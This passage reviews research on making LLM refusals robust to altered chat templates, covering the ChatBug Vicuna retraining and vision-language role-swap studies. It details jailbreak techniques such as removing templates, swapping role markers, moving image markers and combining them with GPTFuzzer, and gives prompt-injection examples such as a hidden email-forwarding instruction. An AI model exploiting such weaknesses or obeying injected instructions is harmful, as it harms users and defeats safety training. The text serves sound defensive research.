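Broken prompts also make the loss mask harder to get right. Software often finds the text to exclude by searching for markers. Apertus 1.5, for example, uses delimiters to identify tool output and exclude it from the loss. A program that searches for the canonical assistant marker will not find it in a raw prompt, and may then compute the loss on the whole text or none of it. A safer method is to record where the prompt ends when rendering it and compute the loss on everything after that point.

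With the Hugging Face trainer, the developer should supply prompts and completions as already formatted text. If the examples are supplied as conversations, the trainer's automatic formatting would erase the varied formatting or wrap one template inside another. Each response should still end with the model's usual end-of-turn token, and the loss should include that token so that the model learns to stop in every format.

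Response length also affects the balance between refusals and helpful answers. Suppose half of the examples are refusals of 30 tokens and the other half are helpful answers of 300 tokens. If the trainer averages the loss over all tokens, refusals make up only 9% of the tokens in that average. The developer can correct this by giving refusals more weight or by averaging the loss within each example first.

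### The share of canonical examples

With equal weights, a quarter of the examples in the worked set use the canonical template. NVIDIA used the same share for variety in how instructions are phrased. The accuracy of early versions of its Nemotron models on identical questions varied by up to 15 percentage points depending on that phrasing. *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity*, a developer note from May 2026, explains how the company built training data to reduce this variation.

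The method keeps each problem fixed and varies the text around it, which consists of a general instruction, such as "Choose the correct answer", and a rule for how to write the answer. Another language model writes new versions of both. Six settings control the variation, including tone, length and strictness, and one of them determines which of eight arrangements is used for the instruction, rule and problem. A model then checks whether each rule still matches the answer format that the grading software expects and whether the assembled prompt is coherent. About 15–20% of the prompts fail at least one check.

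For each training question, the software then uses one canonical prompt with 25% probability and otherwise draws from a pool of about 1,000 varied ones. NVIDIA calls the canonical prompt's share the main setting to tune. At a share such as 90%, the model rarely trains on variations and stays brittle, while at 5% it trains too little on the format in which it has to perform best. NVIDIA chose 25% after internal tests but did not publish scores for other shares.

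Nemotron 3 Nano, one of NVIDIA's open models, was trained on this mixture. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) report in *NeMo Data Designer* that its scores on benchmarks of science, general knowledge, competition mathematics and programming then varied about half as much across phrasings. These benchmarks test ability, not refusals, and only text inside the user's message varied, not role markers or control tokens.

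The 25% share also applies only to multiple-choice questions, because NVIDIA's software leaves other records unchanged. A refusal set can likewise be only part of the training data. If the developer in the example mixed the 8,000 examples with 24,000 ordinary conversations in the canonical template, the canonical share would be 25% within the refusal set but 81% overall. A recipe is hard to copy unless it gives both figures. The developer could raise the share within the refusal set to 50% by showing each canonical example three times, which makes 6,000 canonical examples and 6,000 altered ones.

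*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives some evidence of what happens when a training set has no examples in the canonical format. The researchers taught invented facts to finished chat models, at first without a chat template. This "strongly degraded" the models' ability to follow instructions, so the researchers then wrapped every training sentence in the template. They give no figures for this decline.

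*Broken Tokens?* (2025), a study of how models cope with words split into unusual tokens, trained the base version of Llama 3.2 1B on instructions in several layouts and tested each resulting model. Plain "Question:" and "Answer:" labels worked as a substitute for the chat template. When the training data joined each instruction directly to its response, the model failed to write coherent text, and its spelling score fell from 0.786 to 0.07. A model apparently needs some sign of where the request ends and the reply begins, though that sign can be ordinary words.

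Both results come from training sets in which no example used a template. In the worked set, a quarter of the examples are raw prompts and another quarter use the canonical template. The harm is probably much smaller with this mix, but the developer still has to measure ordinary ability under the canonical template before and after training.

### Grouping examples into batches

Models learn from examples in batches, and how formats are grouped into those batches can affect the result. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared several groupings on four base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on 48 datasets, each with several wordings of its task, and tested on 11 datasets from other kinds of tasks. They scored the outputs with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

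Using one wording per batch gave the most reliable gains. Compared with training on a single wording per dataset, it raised the score under the worst wording from 0.210 to 0.363 for the smaller Llama model and from 0.308 to 0.449 for the smaller Qwen model. Putting all the wordings of an example into the same batch did less well. It narrowed the spread between wordings mainly by lowering the best scores. The gap between chat templates can also shrink this way, so a smaller gap doesn't always mean the model has improved.

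Sadrieh and Štefánik trace this to conflicting updates. When they computed the update for each wording separately, the updates pushed 57–64% of the parameters in opposite directions, so they partly cancel when the wordings share a batch. This may be less of a problem for refusal data, because some of the wordings in the study called for differently written answers, while a refusal is the same in every format.

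In the worked example, a batch size of 16 would give 500 batches, 125 for each format. Every batch should mix harmful and harmless requests, so that no single update favours refusing everything in one format. Shuffling all the examples is a reasonable alternative, and Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend either method before anything more complicated.

One of the more complicated methods is a consistency loss, which penalises a model for responding differently to the same request in different formats. They tested a version called PPCL. For a pair of formats $f$ and $f'$, its loss is

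$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_f + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{f'} + \lambda_3\, \mathrm{JSD}$$

The first two terms are the usual losses in each format. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the model's output probabilities are in the two formats, and is zero when they are identical. The $\lambda$ values set the balance between the terms. PPCL made the two Llama models more consistent on tasks like those in training, but the advantage disappeared on new kinds of tasks. Training on varied wordings without the JSD term had already reduced the divergence by a factor of two to five.

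Even with these methods, the difference between the best and worst wording was 40–57% of performance. Several of them lowered the worst score for the larger Llama model, which was less sensitive to begin with. Varying formats in training helps modestly on these tasks, but the benefit is less certain in larger models.

### Test requests and a fair comparison

The test needs new requests as well as held-out formats, because a model may have memorised which training requests to refuse. Rendering 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in all six formats gives 2,400 prompts. Results on the four training formats show whether refusals carry over to new requests, and results on the two held-out formats show whether they carry over to new layouts as well. With 200 harmful requests per format, an attack success rate of 10% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so small differences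 between formats may be noise.

The test also needs a comparison model, trained on the same 2,000 requests and responses four times, always in the canonical template. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether an improvement comes from the varied formats or from more training.

The comparison matters because ordinary fine-tuning can itself make a model less sensitive to format. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, with one fixed instruction in each run. Choi then tested them on ten other wordings of the instruction and measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of the scores across those wordings. Sensitivity fell by 67–71% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 54–57% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

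At 8 billion parameters, sensitivity fell by 31% with one training instruction and rose by 50% with another. Neither change was statistically reliable by itself, but the difference between them was. Choi kept each model's own chat template throughout, so the study covers the wording of instructions and doesn't show whether refusals would behave the same way when the template changes.

Skills learned in one format can also carry over to other formats. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), 12 models learned to produce random numbers with stated probabilities, always from the same prompt template. The test reworded the prompt as a question, put the numbers into JSON or added an irrelevant sentence about the weather. Every trained model had a lower error on its worst prompt version than the untrained model had on its best. A comparison model trained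 only on refusals in the canonical format might therefore do better on altered formats than the developer expects, and only improvement beyond that model's performance should be attributed to the varied set.

The scoring method can also change the conclusion. On a second task, Choi found that fine-tuning seemed to increase sensitivity when the model wrote its answers freely, but not when the test compared the probabilities of the two allowed answers. For refusals, measuring only the probability of a refusal's first words could likewise give a different result from scoring complete answers. The developer should score complete answers, since those are what users receive.

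## Vicuna retrained on altered templates

As part of the ChatBug study, Jiang and colleagues ran an early test of template augmentation for refusals. They retrained the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna to refuse harmful requests in altered formats as well as in its own. Before retraining, Vicuna failed to refuse 90.6% of harmful requests that arrived without a template. After the longer of two training runs, it refused all of them. They also reported a significant loss in ordinary conversation quality, but the evidence for that loss is much weaker than the evidence for improved refusals.

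### A foreign template or none at all

They first measured how unmodified models respond to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, in up to four formats. In the table below, the first number is the non-refusal rate, the percentage of answers with no stock refusal phrase. The number in brackets is the percentage that Llama Guard 2 classified as unsafe.

| Format | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-3.5 |
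|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical template | 1.1 (0.0) | 0.4 (0.0) | 24.0 (22.9) | 5.6 (3.7) | 9.6 (6.3) |
| No template | 65.4 (50.0) | 17.1 (12.7) | 65.2 (55.6) | 90.6 (40.4) | 86.5 (76.9) |
| Vicuna's template | 1.2 (1.5) | 0.2 (0.0) | 10.8 (4.6) | canonical | 86.2 (77.7) |
| ChatML | 1.3 (0.2) | 5.6 (3.3) | 12.9 (9.0) | 52.3 (37.9) | not tested |

Removing the template raised Llama 3's non-refusal rate from 1.1% to 65.4%, but replacing it with either of the other templates left the rate near 1%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training transfers from one template to another. The Llama 3 results fit that conclusion, though its safety training mostly did not transfer to prompts with no template.

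This fits Leong and colleagues' finding that models store their judgement of a request at the template tokens after it. A foreign template still puts some tokens after the request, unlike a raw prompt. Both foreign templates also include the word "assistant", as does Llama 3's own.

Mistral was safer under both foreign templates than under its own, which has instruction markers but no role names. Perhaps the word "assistant" makes a refusal more likely even in a model whose refusal training did not include it. This is a guess, and GPT-3.5 is a clear exception, since Vicuna's template reduced GPT-3.5's safety about as much as using no template did.

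Vicuna under ChatML is the other exception, and Jiang and colleagues checked whether its tokenizer could be the cause. The tokenizers of all four open models split ChatML's markers into ordinary pieces. Vicuna is built on the base version of Llama 2, so the two models share a vocabulary and their tokenizers split the markers into the same pieces. Yet Vicuna failed to refuse 52.3% of the requests, while Llama 2 failed to refuse only 5.6%.

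The difference must therefore come from training. Llama 2's developers gave it extensive safety training. LMSYS, the research group behind Vicuna, trained an earlier version of the model on conversations that users had shared (*Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, 2023). A model that learned to refuse from such data may well refuse less reliably in a new format.

A missing template also makes other attacks more effective. GPTFuzzer, a program that generates and mutates jailbreak prompts, got past Llama 2's refusals in 9.0% of cases with the canonical template. Removing the template without using a jailbreak got past them in 17.1%. Combining the two raised the rate to 99.2%, and Llama Guard 2 classified 83.3% of the answers as unsafe. So a model that seems fairly safe on plain prompts without a template may have little protection against someone who also uses a jailbreak.

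### The retraining

Jiang and colleagues chose Vicuna for the retraining because it had the highest average attack success rate. They used 60% of the AdvBench requests (312) for training and the other 40% for testing. They then added altered versions of the training requests, some with mismatched templates and some with the start of a compliant reply already written for the model. Every altered example had a prewritten refusal as its target response.

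They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that share an inner dimension $r$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. They set $r = 16$ and $\alpha = 32$, with 32 examples per batch. At that batch size, one pass over 312 requests in a single format takes about ten updates. They trained one copy of Vicuna for 5 epochs (passes over the data) and another for 20, so even the longer run was small by the standards of chat training.

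For comparison, they tested two defences that leave Vicuna's weights unchanged. The first, a safety reminder, adds two sentences about responsible behaviour at the start of the conversation and one more after the request.

The second changes how the software picks the first two tokens of the reply. It comes from *SafeDecoding* (2024), a paper that shares several authors with ChatBug, and it uses a second copy of the model that has had extra safety training. If the original model gives a token probability $p$ and the safer copy gives it $p'$, the software scores the token as

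$$p + 3(p' - p)$$

and then rescales the scores of the candidate tokens so that they add up to 1. A token with probability 0.1 in the original and 0.3 in the safer copy scores 0.7, so a mild preference for refusing becomes a strong one.

The results for all versions of Vicuna are below, with Llama Guard 2's figures again in brackets. MT-Bench scores conversation quality from 1 to 10.

| Defence | Canonical template | No template | ChatML | MT-Bench |
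|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 (3.7) | 90.6 (40.4) | 52.3 (37.9) | 6.28 |
| Safety reminder | 5.4 (5.8) | 23.3 (16.3) | 3.8 (2.7) | 6.07 |
| Changed decoding | 0.2 (0.0) | 75.4 (55.0) | 5.0 (3.3) | 5.93 |
| Retraining, 5 epochs | 1.3 (0.0) | 1.3 (2.6) | 35.3 (33.3) | 6.15 |
| Retraining, 20 epochs | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 6.02 |

After five epochs, the model refused almost all requests given as raw prompts but still failed to refuse about a third of them under ChatML. After 20 epochs, it refused every request in all three formats.

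The test set seems to have been smaller than described. Forty percent of AdvBench is 208 requests, but the percentages for the retrained models match whole numbers of requests out of 156, not 208 (35.3%, for example, is 55 out of 156). The figures for the other rows match the full set of 520. The table therefore compares results on different sets of requests, though this difference can't explain improvements this large. Zero failures in 156 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%.

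The other defences did worse on raw prompts. Changed decoding helped little, possibly because the safer copy's own refusals also depend on the template, and Llama Guard 2 flagged more answers as unsafe with it than with no defence. The reminder did much better than changed decoding and, without any training, also beat five epochs of retraining under ChatML by a wide margin. However, anyone who writes the whole prompt can leave out the reminder as easily as the template, while the effects of retraining stay in the weights.

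### Is the loss in quality real?

Jiang and colleagues call the fall in the MT-Bench score from 6.28 to 6.02 a "significant cost" and conclude that developers must trade safety against helpfulness. The fall is 0.26 points, or about 4%. The reminder lowered the score by 0.21 points and changed decoding lowered it by 0.35, but both gave less protection than 20 epochs of retraining. Five epochs lowered it by 0.13. If these differences are real, retraining lowered the score no more than the alternatives did, relative to the protection it gave.

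Retraining lowered Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.28 to 6.02, a smaller loss than Jiang and colleagues' comparison with Llama 2 suggests. They compare 6.28 to the score of Llama 2 70B and describe 6.02 as worse than that of Llama 2 7B. But *leaderboard table 20231108* (2023), a copy of the public MT-Bench rankings, lists 6.86 for the 70B model and 6.27 for the 7B model, so Vicuna was level with the 7B model before retraining and slightly below it afterwards.

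The same table gives Vicuna 7B a score of 6.17, while *SafeDecoding* reports 6.70 for an untouched Vicuna 7B, although it may not be the same version. The difference of 0.53 points is twice the drop attributed to retraining. The effect of changed decoding also varies between papers, lowering Vicuna's score by 0.07 points in *SafeDecoding* and by 0.35 in ChatBug. *SafeDecoding* also reports a drop of 0.31 points for Llama 2, from 6.38 to 6.07, and calls it negligible, so it is hard to see why the drop of 0.26 after retraining should count as significant.

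MT-Bench is an imprecise measure of differences this small. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and another language model grades the answers. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines a benchmark's separability as the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. Across 20 models, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4 Turbo, MT-Bench separated only 22.6% of the pairs at the 95% level, a figure that *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) also reports. Two other automatic benchmarks separated more than 80%.

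Non-overlapping intervals are a strict standard, and two versions of one model answering the same questions allow a more sensitive comparison. The usual method, which Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* recommends for scores in general, is to calculate a standard error and multiply it by 1.96 for a 95% interval. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the change in score from prompt to prompt, and $n$ is the number of prompts, the margin of error on the average change is

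$$1.96 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With $n = 160$, a drop of 0.26 points exceeds this margin only if $s$ is below about 1.7, which is a demanding condition on a ten-point scale. If one prompt in eight moved up or down by five points and the rest stayed the same, $s$ would be too large. Follow-ups are also closely related to the questions they follow, so it is safer to treat each pair as one observation. With $n = 80$, $s$ would have to be below 1.2.

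Jiang and colleagues report neither $s$ nor any repeat runs, so the 0.26-point drop could be noise. The score fell twice in a row, from 6.28 to 6.15 and then 6.02, but two small drops in single runs are only weak evidence that longer training slightly lowers the score.

The grader is probably a minor source of the noise. Li, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo grade one model three times on a larger benchmark they built, and the scores ranged only from 22.75 to 23.05 out of 100. The choice of questions probably matters more, and the settings used to generate the answers may too.

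Even if the loss is real, the altered templates might not have caused it. Jiang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same requests using only the canonical template. Training on several hundred repetitions of a prepared refusal could make a model's ordinary answers slightly worse in any format. Some of the gain in safety may also come from the additional refusal training rather than the altered templates.

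### Adding harmless examples

In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues describe three more runs, in which they mixed in harmless examples from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions. These runs provide better evidence of a drawback than the main experiment does, but they are harder to interpret.

| Share in the mixture | Epochs | No template | ChatML | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.6 (0.0) | 89.5 (79.5) | 5.37 |
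| 80% | 5 | 0.6 (0.0) | 33.3 (33.3) | 6.36 |
| 80% | 20 | 0.6 (0.6) | 28.9 (23.0) | 5.26 |

Two of the three models lost about a point on MT-Bench, and those losses are probably real. By the formula above, even with 80 observations, chance differences between questions would explain a drop that large only if $s$ were above 4, which is implausible for two versions of one model. The third model scored 6.36, slightly higher than the original Vicuna.

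The paper first describes the percentages as the share of harmless examples but later refers to 80% as the share of harmful ones. Neither reading explains all the results. If 80% of the examples were harmless, it is odd that this mixture protected better under ChatML than the one with only 20% harmless examples. If 80% were harmful, it is odd that the model trained on fewer harmless examples held better conversations after the same number of epochs. Some of the pattern may be due to chance, since each setting was run only once.

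The runs show that a severe loss is possible but not inevitable. They give little reason to think the altered templates caused it, because the harmful examples in the main experiment used the same kind of templates and lowered the score by at most 0.26 points. The loss may instead have come from harmless answers that were worse than Vicuna's own, or from training settings that suited the larger mixture poorly.

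### What the retrained models learned

Jiang and colleagues do not list the mismatched templates they trained on, so ChatML may have been among them. If it was, the test used new requests but no new formats, and the perfect scores after 20 epochs are weaker evidence for template augmentation than they would be if ChatML had been held out.

The results weakly suggest that ChatML was missing from the training data or rare in it. After five epochs, the model in the main experiment refused nearly all raw prompts but only about two-thirds of the ChatML requests. In the 20% mixture, the non-refusal rate under ChatML rose from 52.3% in the untouched model to 89.5%, while raw prompts stayed at 0.6%. It would be strange for a model to get so much worse at refusing in a format it was being trained to refuse in. But if ChatML was held out, the benefit to new formats was very unreliable, with non-refusal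 rates ranging from 0% to 89.5% depending on the mixture and the length of training.

Jiang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal directly. MT-Bench would reveal an extreme case, since a refusal is a poor answer to a harmless question. In *SafeDecoding*, a filter lowered Llama 2's MT-Bench score to 1.31, apparently by mistaking many of its harmless answers for harmful ones. The retrained Vicuna scored 6.02, so it still answered most ordinary questions in its canonical template. However, it may have become more likely to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, which MT-Bench does not focus on.

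A larger gap is that the tests of altered formats used only harmful requests. The main experiment's training data had the same gap, because AdvBench contains no harmless requests. Jiang and colleagues do not mention altering the AlpacaEval examples in the later mixtures. If those examples all used the canonical template, every raw prompt in the training data came with a refusal, and the model could have learned to refuse whenever the template was missing.

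Such a rule would explain why all five retrained models refused at least 98% of harmful raw prompts, even though their results under ChatML varied. A real improvement in judging raw prompts would explain it equally well. Jiang and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by giving the same models MT-Bench's harmless questions without a template and counting the refusals.

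## Vision-language models trained on swapped roles and moved image markers

In *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues (2025) trained three vision-language models, which read images as well as text. The models' chat templates include a marker that shows where the image enters the sequence. The training used altered layouts of both harmful and harmless requests, which avoids a weakness of the Vicuna experiment, where every altered training example ended in a refusal.

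Before training, the average attack success rate on AdvBench was between 21% and 75%, depending on the model. Afterwards it was below 3% for all three models. But the models had trained on every layout in the test. Half of those layouts also swap the user and assistant role markers, which models need in order to work out whose instructions to follow.

### Text written in the user's turn

In ordinary refusal data, every refusal appears in the assistant's turn. Shayegani and colleagues argue that safety training therefore leaves the user's turn largely untrained. If someone makes the model write its reply under the user's marker, it has had little training to refuse there.

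They first noticed this while generating synthetic conversations in which Llama 3.1 8B wrote both sides. They supplied only the opening question, which asked how to cheat on taxes without getting caught. The model refused in every assistant turn, but the user turns it wrote became manipulative and insulting. One conversation is weak evidence, and a pushy user is a realistic continuation of that question. Still, developers make training data this way, so later models could be trained on bad user turns.

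*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) gives more systematic evidence that training neglects the user's turn. The study had 11 open models answer a question and then write the user's next message. When the software always picked the most probable token, most of the models rarely wrote a message that reacted to the answer. They often repeated the original question or carried on as the assistant. The largest Qwen3.5 model solved 96.8% of a set of school math problems but almost never wrote a sensible follow-up to its own solutions. With more random sampling, a smaller Qwen3.5 model's rate of sensible follow-ups on the same problems rose from 0% to 22%, so the model has the ability, but training has not made it the default. The study did not measure safety.

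### Eight layouts and one objective

Role swapping exchanges the user and assistant markers, so the request appears under the assistant's marker and the reply begins with the user's. The words of the request stay the same.

The image marker can be absent, in its usual place, just before the marker that opens the reply, or just after that marker. Each of these four settings can be paired with normal or swapped roles, which makes eight layouts. Two of these occur in ordinary use, where the roles are normal and people send requests with or without an image.

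For training, Shayegani and colleagues applied all eight layouts to every request. If $A(x)$ is the set of eight versions of request $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss on the response, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \left[\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \sum_{x' \in A(x)} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x', \text{refusal}) + \sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \sum_{x' \in A(x)} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x', \text{answer})\right]$$

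In words, the model learns to refuse each harmful request in every layout and to answer each harmless request normally in every layout.

The dataset combined 4,994 harmful requests from an existing training set with 5,000 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The researchers used 80% (7,995 requests) for training and the rest for validation. If each training request appeared in all eight layouts, as in the training objective, the model trained on 63,960 examples, or about 2,000 updates at a batch size of 32. A quarter of those examples used one of the two ordinary layouts.

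The models were Qwen2-VL, LLaVA 1.5 and Phi-3.5-vision, the first two with about 7 billion parameters each. Shayegani and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters on the language part of each model and left the image-processing part unchanged. They made one pass over the data because more training led to overfitting. They paired requests at random with harmful or harmless images so that the image would not predict the response. They kept the two test images, one of firearms and one of flowers, out of the training set.

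### Results on harmful requests

The table shows the percentage of 520 AdvBench requests that got an answer Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe. Every layout with an image uses the firearms image. Qwen's results after training were zero in every layout, so they have no column.

| Image marker | Roles | Qwen before | LLaVA before | LLaVA after | Phi before | Phi after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
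| Absent | normal | 0.8 | 26.7 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Absent | swapped | 7.5 | 66.4 | 1.9 | 61.4 | 5.4 |
| Usual place | normal | 6.2 | 59.0 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Usual place | swapped | 26.0 | 69.2 | 5.6 | 55.6 | 3.1 |
| Just before reply marker | normal | 7.7 | 85.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Just before reply marker | swapped | 30.0 | 46.7 | 6.4 | 61.9 | 3.3 |
| Just after reply marker | normal | 31.7 | 66.7 | 5.4 | 51.0 | 1.9 |
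| Just after reply marker | swapped | 32.0 | 71.7 | 6.5 | 58.3 | 3.7 |

Before training, the models had different weaknesses. Swapping the roles made Phi about ten times as likely to answer a harmful text-only request, but moving the image to just before the reply marker had little effect. Qwen withstood either change alone fairly well but did much worse with both. LLaVA was unsafe in almost every setting, and adding an image in the usual place more than doubled the rate at which it answered harmful requests. The image's content made little difference, since flowers gave nearly the same results as firearms.

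The effect of role swapping fits earlier findings about where models represent whether a request is harmful. Zhang and colleagues report that, within the assistant's header, the internal vector at the word "assistant" often gives the clearest signal that a request is harmful. In a swapped layout, that word comes before the request, so its vector cannot contain any information about the request.

However, a model writing in the user's turn is not always less safe. On HarmBench's 200 requests, swapping the roles without an image cut Qwen's attack success rate from 17% to 4%. Combining role swapping with a moved image makes the attack more successful only by some measures, although Shayegani and colleagues write that it does so consistently. With the image just before the reply marker, swapping LLaVA's roles raised the rate from 88% to 93% by phrase matching but lowered it from 85% to 47% by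 Llama Guard. Phrase matching is a poor measure here because a model that writes as the user may neither refuse nor help.

Training reduced nearly all the high rates to a few percent. The results were averaged over both judges and seven layouts, including the ordinary layout with an image but not the ordinary text-only layout. On AdvBench, the average rate fell from 21.3% to 0% for Qwen, from 75.0% to 2.6% for LLaVA and from 47.4% to 2.3% for Phi. On HarmBench, it fell from 31.6% to 0% for Qwen, from 74.1% to 5.9% for LLaVA and from 49.8% to 5.4% for Phi.

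The ordinary layouts do not all show an improvement after training. By Llama Guard's count, Phi's rate of unsafe answers on AdvBench rose slightly with text only and rose from 1.4% (7 requests) to 3.5% (18 requests) with an image. Phrase matching found fewer failures to refuse after training in both cases. Some of the trained model's answers may contain both a refusal phrase and unsafe content, or Llama Guard may have misclassified them.

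As with Vicuna, no comparison model was trained in the ordinary layouts alone, so the additional refusal training may explain some of the improvement. LLaVA's rate on plain text-only requests fell from 26.7% to 4.2%, and part of that gain might have carried over to the altered layouts even without examples of them in training.

### What the training cost

Shayegani and colleagues tested over-refusal with 520 harmless Alpaca requests in all eight layouts, and ordinary ability with VQA-v2, a benchmark of questions about images. The results for the two ordinary layouts and VQA-v2, in percent, were:

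| Model | Harmless requests refused, text only | Harmless requests refused, image in usual place | VQA-v2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3.5 → 2.1 | 8.3 → 4.0 | 81.5 → 81.7 |
| LLaVA | 1.9 → 5.0 | 3.1 → 5.6 | 67.9 → 63.1 |
| Phi | 1.9 → 6.0 | 7.5 → 7.1 | 62.9 → 71.9 |

No trained model refused more than 11% of the harmless requests in the altered layouts. So the models did not learn to refuse every request in an unusual layout, which the Vicuna experiment had not ruled out. This is the study's best evidence that the training works as intended.

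The training had small side effects. Refusals of harmless requests fell in 12 of the 24 combinations of model and layout and rose in the other 12, although Shayegani and colleagues say they fell in most cases. All eight of LLaVA's rates rose, and Phi's rate in the ordinary text-only layout tripled. The test requests came from the same collection as the harmless training requests, and few of them are likely to sound dangerous, so the test is weak evidence of how often the models refuse harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Shayegani and colleagues counted refusals but did not score the quality of answers in the altered layouts.

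LLaVA lost almost five points on VQA-v2, which the paper calls minimal, and Phi gained nine. All six accuracy figures correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 520, so the test probably had only 520 questions, which would give each figure a margin of error of about four points. LLaVA's loss could therefore be partly noise, but Phi's gain is harder to explain by chance. Training on text instructions and refusals should not greatly improve how well a model interprets images, so Phi may have learned to phrase its answers in a way the scoring accepts.

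### How the layouts shift activations

To see why the altered layouts work, Shayegani and colleagues used the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had found in text models. At each layer, this direction, $r$, is the average last-token vector for 500 harmful requests minus the average for 500 harmless ones, so $-r$ points from the harmful requests towards the harmless ones.

For each layout, they then took the harmful requests that got past the model's refusals under that layout and measured the average shift $a$ it caused in the last token's vector. The cosine similarity between $a$ and $-r$ was well above chance for every layout, so all the layouts move the vectors of harmful requests roughly towards those of harmless ones.

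Cosine similarity measures only direction, and combining two changes sometimes lowered it slightly even though the attack success rate rose. The length of the shift along $-r$ explained the results better:

$$c = \frac{a \cdot (-r)}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means the layout moves requests no closer to the harmless ones along this direction, and 1 means it moves them the full distance between the two averages. For Qwen with swapped roles and the image just before the reply marker, $c$ came close to 1 in the middle layers, well above its value for either change alone.

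The same measure explained the results when Shayegani and colleagues combined role swapping with known jailbreaks. On Qwen, swapping the roles raised the success rate from 7% to 77% for a jailbreak that forbids the usual refusal phrases, but lowered it from 18% to 1% for a role-play jailbreak. Cosine similarity fell by the same small amount for both, but $c$ increased for the first and decreased for the second. They did not test these combined attacks on the trained models, so it is unknown whether the training protects against them.

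The last token belongs to a different marker when the roles change, so part of the shift in this analysis may come from the marker rather than from a changed judgement of the request. Measuring harmless requests in the same layouts would have separated the two effects. Shayegani and colleagues also did not repeat the analysis after training, so they cannot say what the training changed inside the models.

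A model may still recognise harm despite a shift towards harmless requests. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) measures the internal signal of harm when a role-play prompt surrounds a harmful request. For requests that the models stopped refusing, the signal at the request's tokens stayed similar to the one without role-play, with an alignment of 0.75–0.80. At the start of the assistant's turn, it fell to 0.09–0.14, compared with 0.26–0.30 when the models still refused. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that use tools similarly keep much of their information about harm but turn it into refusals less robustly. If swapped roles have the same effect, that would help explain why one pass over the data was enough.

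### Eight formats or any format?

Shayegani and colleagues conclude that their training makes a model refuse based on a request's content, regardless of its structure. Their tests used new requests and new images but no held-out layouts, so the models may only have learned the eight layouts separately.

All eight layouts also contain complete role markers in a regular order, so the results don't show whether the trained models would refuse when given a raw prompt, a foreign template or a template with damaged markers.

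The design would have made it easy to test held-out formats. The models could have been trained on swapped roles and moved images separately, then tested on layouts with both changes. Success would have shown that they could at least handle new combinations of familiar changes. A stronger test would have left role swapping out of training entirely, because a model trained only on moved images has seen no examples of writing a refusal in the user's turn.

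### Roles also carry authority

The most serious objection to this training is that role markers indicate whose instructions carry authority, as well as where a request begins and ends. Suppose an assistant reads a web page for a user, and someone has hidden an instruction in the page to forward the user's email, an attack called prompt injection. The instruction may look like any other request. The main sign that the model shouldn't obey it is that it arrives as tool output rather than as a message from the user.

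The harmless half of the training objective could teach a model to obey any instruction, whatever role it appears in. When the roles are swapped, a harmless request appears under the assistant's marker, and the model learns over thousands of examples to carry it out. Removing these examples would bring back the risk that the model refuses harmless requests in swapped layouts.

Refusal training does not prevent prompt injection. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injection by the parties involved. A jailbreak involves a trusted model provider and an untrusted user who wants something the provider forbids. Prompt injection involves a trusted provider, a trusted application developer and an untrusted source of data. The planted instruction can be harmless in itself, in which case no refusal training would make a model refuse it. For example, a job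 applicant might hide the words "print 10" in a résumé that a model is supposed to score from 1 to 10.

### Training models to respect roles

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output. They used two kinds of examples to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this order. For the first kind, in which the instructions agree, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces in messages of different rank and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For the second, in which a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher one, they trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the lower one, or to refuse if it couldn't proceed.

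The training made the model more resistant to every type of attack tested. Its robustness to jailbreaks improved by over 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused or ignored some harmless requests that it should have followed.

Chen and colleagues use only two ranks, prompt and data, separated by reserved markers. Their software removes those markers from incoming data so that nobody can forge them. They train a base model on ordinary examples and on examples whose data contains an extra instruction, and the model learns to ignore that instruction. Each of their handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. An automated attack that optimises a string of characters still succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97%. Their defence depends on the model treating the same sentence differently on either side of a marker, and training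 on swapped roles might weaken that distinction.

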